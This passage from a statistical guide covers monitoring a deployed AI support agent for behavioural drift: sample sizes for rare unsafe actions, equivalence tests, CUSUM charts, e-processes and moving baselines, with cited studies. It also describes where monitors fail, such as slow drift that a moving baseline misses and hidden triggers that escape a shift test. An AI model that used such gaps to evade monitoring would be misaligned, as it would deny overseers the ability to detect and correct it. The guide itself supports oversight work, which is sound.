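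| Five copies, all on one day | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| Five copies, each on a different day | 1,000 | 2.8 |

Repeats reduce only the last term of the formula, so with one copy tested on one day the standard error cannot fall below 5.8 points.

A team studying only its own agent can leave out V_history, because it is not using that agent to estimate how others have changed. The standard error is then 3.4 points with one run and 3.0 with five runs on one day, but 1.6 with runs on five different days.

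New histories are usually the most expensive part of a study. If we consider only V_history and V_reply, the best number of replies per copy on each date is

√[(cost of a history / cost of a reply) × (V_reply / V_history)]

If a history costs as much as 3,000 replies, this gives √(3,000 × 12), or about 190 replies from each copy. Collecting thousands from each would leave too little money for more copies.

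Adding a new complaint also gives the supplier more information than repeating an old one, because it reduces both V_item/*I* and the last term. In experiments in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, sending 5 prompts 10 times each detected changes to a model better than sending one prompt 50 times. Repeats are mainly useful for finding which complaints the agent treats differently. Cacioli estimates that three repeats give a reliability of 0.90, but the many questions that models always got right or always got wrong raise that figure. For a question with a 50% success rate, three repeats leave a standard error of 29 percentage points.

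### When to test

Suppose the shop can run 20 tests of its agent over 20 weeks, either about one a week or ten at the start and ten at the end. If the agent changes in a straight line, testing only at the ends estimates the slope more precisely. With *n* tests over a period *T* and an error of *s* in each test, the slope's standard error is 2*s*/(*T*√*n*) for tests at the two ends and about 3.5*s*/(*T*√*n*) for evenly spaced tests. If each test has an error of 3.5 points, these standard errors are 0.08 and 0.13 points a week.

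This advantage can disappear if the shop runs all ten tests at each end on a single day, because scores may also shift from day to day and tests run on the same day share that shift. If the daily shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard errors are 0.16 for tests at the ends and 0.15 for evenly spaced tests. Spreading each group of ten over several days would restore most of the advantage.

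Testing only at the two ends also can't show the shape of the change, and if something unusual happened on the final test day, the result would look like a trend. Running a third of the tests in the middle raises the 2 in the formula to about 2.4 but shows whether the midpoint lies on a straight line between the ends.

A shop that saves its agent's state every week can postpone this choice, as long as the underlying model stays available. The shop can test the first and last states, then test the ones in between only if those two differ. If there was a single jump, testing the middle state shows which half contains it, and repeating this about five times is enough to find the week it happened. Testing the saved states on the same day also removes most of the day-to-day variation from the comparison.

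### Rare unsafe actions

Safety tests often look for actions that an agent seldom takes. Suppose the support agent does something unsafe, such as revealing another customer's address, in 2% of test queries at release. To detect a rise to 5%, the shop needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent queries on each date. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a rise of this size four times out of five. The formula gives 585, and a slightly more exact version gives about 590. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 queries on each date.

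The same formula shows that the original test of the support agent was much too small. It needed about 1,030 complaints on each date to detect a rise in refunds from 10% to 14% with 80% power. With 200, it would have detected that rise less than a quarter of the time.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners are commonly advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. Such a collection can reveal kinds of failure, but it gives little information about a low failure rate. An agent that acts unsafely in 5% of cases would get through 10 cases with no unsafe action 60% of the time, and through 50 cases about 8% of the time.

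The queries also have to be independent. Running 59 scenarios ten times each produces 590 results, but if results from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect makes them equivalent to only about 107 independent results. Using the same scenarios on both dates can help, because many differences between scenarios cancel out. If every scenario that was unsafe at release stayed unsafe, about 260 pairs would be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 5%.

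If the shop sees no unsafe actions in *n* queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe actions is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 300 queries, the limit is about 1%. At that rate, an agent with 500 customers a day would take about five unsafe actions daily. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 queries without an unsafe action.

### Showing that an agent has stayed the same

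Suppose an agent refunds 10% of 200 complaints at release and 11% of another 200 later. The difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 7. The test therefore has not shown that the agent stayed the same, and a smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant change.

To claim that the agent is stable, the shop needs an equivalence test. It first decides how large a change it can tolerate, such as 3 points in either direction. It then runs two tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a fall that large. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. Here the interval runs from −4 to +6, so the shop can claim neither that the agent changed nor that it remained stable.

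Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this reasoning to models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. None of the 16 claims of equivalence in the audit stated a numerical tolerance in advance. Singh also calculated how many questions such a claim needs:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d*/*m*²

In this formula, *m* is the tolerance and *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. The median *d* across 1,707 comparisons was 12%. At that value, a tolerance of 2 points requires 1,855 questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed.

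These figures are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. The 0.84 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, but both must succeed to show equivalence. If the models are equally accurate, both succeed only 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended power and raises the requirement to about 2,570 questions.

Even when two models are proven equivalent, the proof applies only to their average performance. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right.

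For unsafe actions, the shop usually needs to rule out only an increase. If the true rate stays at 2%, ruling out a rise of one percentage point or more with 80% power takes about 2,400 independent queries on each date.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest tolerance that its data support instead of fixing one in advance. For the refund rate, that tolerance is the observed change of 1 point plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 6 points. The shop can report that the rate changed by less than about 6 points and let readers judge whether that is good enough. The standard error must still account for day-to-day shifts.

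### Repeated checks

Testing an agent every day increases the chance of at least one false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 independent checks is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Checks that compare each day's score with the same release score are not independent, and a release score that is unusually high or low by chance can cause many false alarms in a row.

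The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of general machine-learning monitoring, examined 30 days of data without drift. One common index raised alarms nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 samples per day. The correction reduced false alarms in three statistical detectors but made them less sensitive to real drift.

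Because the shop can save its agent's state, it can also repeat the test after every alarm. If the repeat uses new runs of both the release state and the current state on another day, both tests will flag an unchanged agent only about 0.25% of the time. Over 30 checks, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is about 7%. But both tests must also flag a real change, so two tests with 80% power detect it only 64% of the time.

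### The cumulative-sum chart

Separate daily checks ignore evidence from earlier days. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up, so a small change can become visible over time. To detect a rise in unsafe actions from 2% to 5%, the shop keeps a running total and updates it after each query:

1. Start the total at zero.
2. After an unsafe action, add log(0.05/0.02) = 0.916. This is the natural logarithm of how much likelier the action is at a rate of 5% than at 2%.
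3. After a safe action, add log(0.95/0.98), which lowers the total by 0.031.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 4.

At a rate of 2%, unsafe actions are about 50 queries apart on average, and 30 safe queries cancel one out. At 5%, they are about 20 queries apart, so the total rises by about 0.33 every 20 queries. If they came at regular intervals, the eleventh unsafe action would set off the alarm.

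A standard approximation puts the average time between false alarms at about 5,700 queries, and the average delay in detecting a rise to 5% at about 200 queries. With 50 queries a day, the shop would get a false alarm about every 16 weeks and detect the rise in about four days. Raising the threshold to 6 would increase the time between false alarms to about 45,000 queries, but would increase the delay to only about 325 queries. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives the general rule that the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly.

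The chart needs fewer queries than the comparison of two dates partly because it treats the 2% rate at release as known. An estimate of 2% from 590 queries has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the true rate at release was one standard error higher, at 2.6%, the chart would give a false alarm about every 1,600 queries.

Researchers have begun to use CUSUM charts on language models, though mostly within one answer or conversation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used them to find the point at which a model starts making things up. The best version detected the onset after about 12 tokens on average. Adding up evidence across tokens, instead of judging each one separately, made detection roughly three to five tokens faster at the same rate of false alarms.

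*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three models in 100-turn conversations that required them to keep track of things such as budgets and stock. With the full conversation in context, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions did not get harder. The decline began at once, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. The models' answers also became more alike as accuracy fell, so a monitor that checked only for inconsistency would have missed the decline.

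Şenol then gave the models a correct summary instead of the full conversation, which kept accuracy high until the questions became harder. A CUSUM chart of accuracy detected only 6 of 18 planned changes in difficulty with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, counting only alarms within 33 turns. This was partly because the chart could not give an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A revised chart detected 14 and 15 of the changes, respectively, but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations. In simulations, a chart of one conversation detected changes reliably only when accuracy fell by about 50 points. Combining 18 conversations reduced the required fall to 10 points.

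Establishing the false-alarm rate also takes a lot of testing. With no false alarms in 12 unchanged conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 unchanged conversations with no false alarms.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever giving one, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

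We can think of these tests as a series of bets. The shop starts with £1 and bets that the rate of unsafe actions has risen from 2% to 5%. It multiplies its money by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 after an unsafe action, and by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969 after a safe one. If the rate is still 2%, the bets are fair, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every query and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process.

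The logarithms of these multipliers are the steps in the CUSUM chart, but unlike the chart, the money is not reset to £1 after a bad run. If the agent stays at 2% for 1,000 queries, the shop will lose nearly everything, and it would then take about 930 queries at 5% to reach £20. If the rate had risen on the first day, it would have taken about 180. Practical versions limit this delay by adjusting the size of the bets.

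*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) used such a test to look for changes in how toxic a model's answers were. The researchers trained three open models to lose their safety behaviour and compared versions from different stages of that training with the originals. For Llama 3, the test detected even the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts in nearly 80% of runs, and it detected larger changes within hundreds of prompts. It gave false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between unchanged models. The evaluator can set a tolerance so that small changes do not count. The researchers warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that affects only a few prompts.

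*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for model services that sends 800 short requests per check. In controlled experiments with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version and other technical changes at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect, or 14,400 requests. On real services, it raised an alarm at nearly every check of one provider and never for another. One provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a failure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses far fewer requests by choosing prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, so that even a tiny change to the model can alter it. This method checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The paper estimates that hourly checks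 would cost about $0.52 per service per year. Both methods can show that a service has changed, but not whether the change matters to users.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used an e-process to detect changes in the judge. The current judge repeatedly rescored 200 fixed answers that people had already rated, so a change in the agent could not affect the result. On streams of 1,200 items with no change, the e-process gave false alarms in 3% of runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, gave false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

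When Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the e-process detected it in 97% and 83% of runs, with median delays of 498 and 555 items. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the new version in only 8% and 40% of runs. The e-process needed only 120 and 140 items to detect a larger artificial change. A shop could run this check alongside its tests of the agent. If the judge's scores on the fixed answers had stayed the same, an alarm about the refund rate would be more likely to result from a change in the agent.

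An e-process is reliable only if its assumptions hold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that look for errors while a model is still writing an answer. With one model, an e-process that had to learn the usual pattern of scores from data exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. A simpler monitor, which raised an alarm when a score fell below a calibrated threshold, stayed within its limits and caught errors earlier, although the e-processes caught more errors overall.

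### When ordinary learning sets off the alarm

These methods compare the agent with a baseline, but a learning agent is supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged information and updated their memories as the correct answers to some questions changed. A control chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly gave alarms as the agents learned, while a chart that compared each result with the previous 200 steps mostly did not.

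The moving baseline made slow drift hard to detect. When the researchers made one agent start giving bad answers, the chart detected the change if the agent reached its full rate of bad answers within 10 steps, but mostly missed it if the same increase took 800 steps. Over the longer period, the baseline moved along with the agents, while the other agents' accuracy gradually fell. CUSUM charts have the same weakness if they use a moving baseline. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack.

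A moving baseline shows whether the agent has changed unusually fast in recent weeks, but behavioural drift is a matter of how far it has moved since release. The shop can keep the release state as its baseline, set a tolerance for acceptable learning, and have staff review any change beyond it. If they approve the change, they can make the new state the baseline and keep a record of the old one, so they can check whether several small approved changes have added up to a large one that nobody has approved.

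### Tracking many measures

The shop may also want to track discounts, rudeness, privacy and many other behaviours. With 20 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, even if the shop checks only once. Dividing the 5% among the measures keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but delays detection. In the betting test, each measure would have to reach £400 instead of £20. The natural logarithm of the target doubles from 3 to 6, so a rise from 2% to 5% on one measure would take about twice as many queries to detect.

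Combining the measures into one average avoids the correction but can hide a local change. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics missed a mild fall in quality confined to one topic at every budget tested. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same budgets.

The shop can choose a few measures in advance, such as unsafe actions and the refund rate, for formal alarms and divide the 5% among them. It can still look through the other measures for surprises, but should confirm anything it finds with new runs on the saved states before acting on it.
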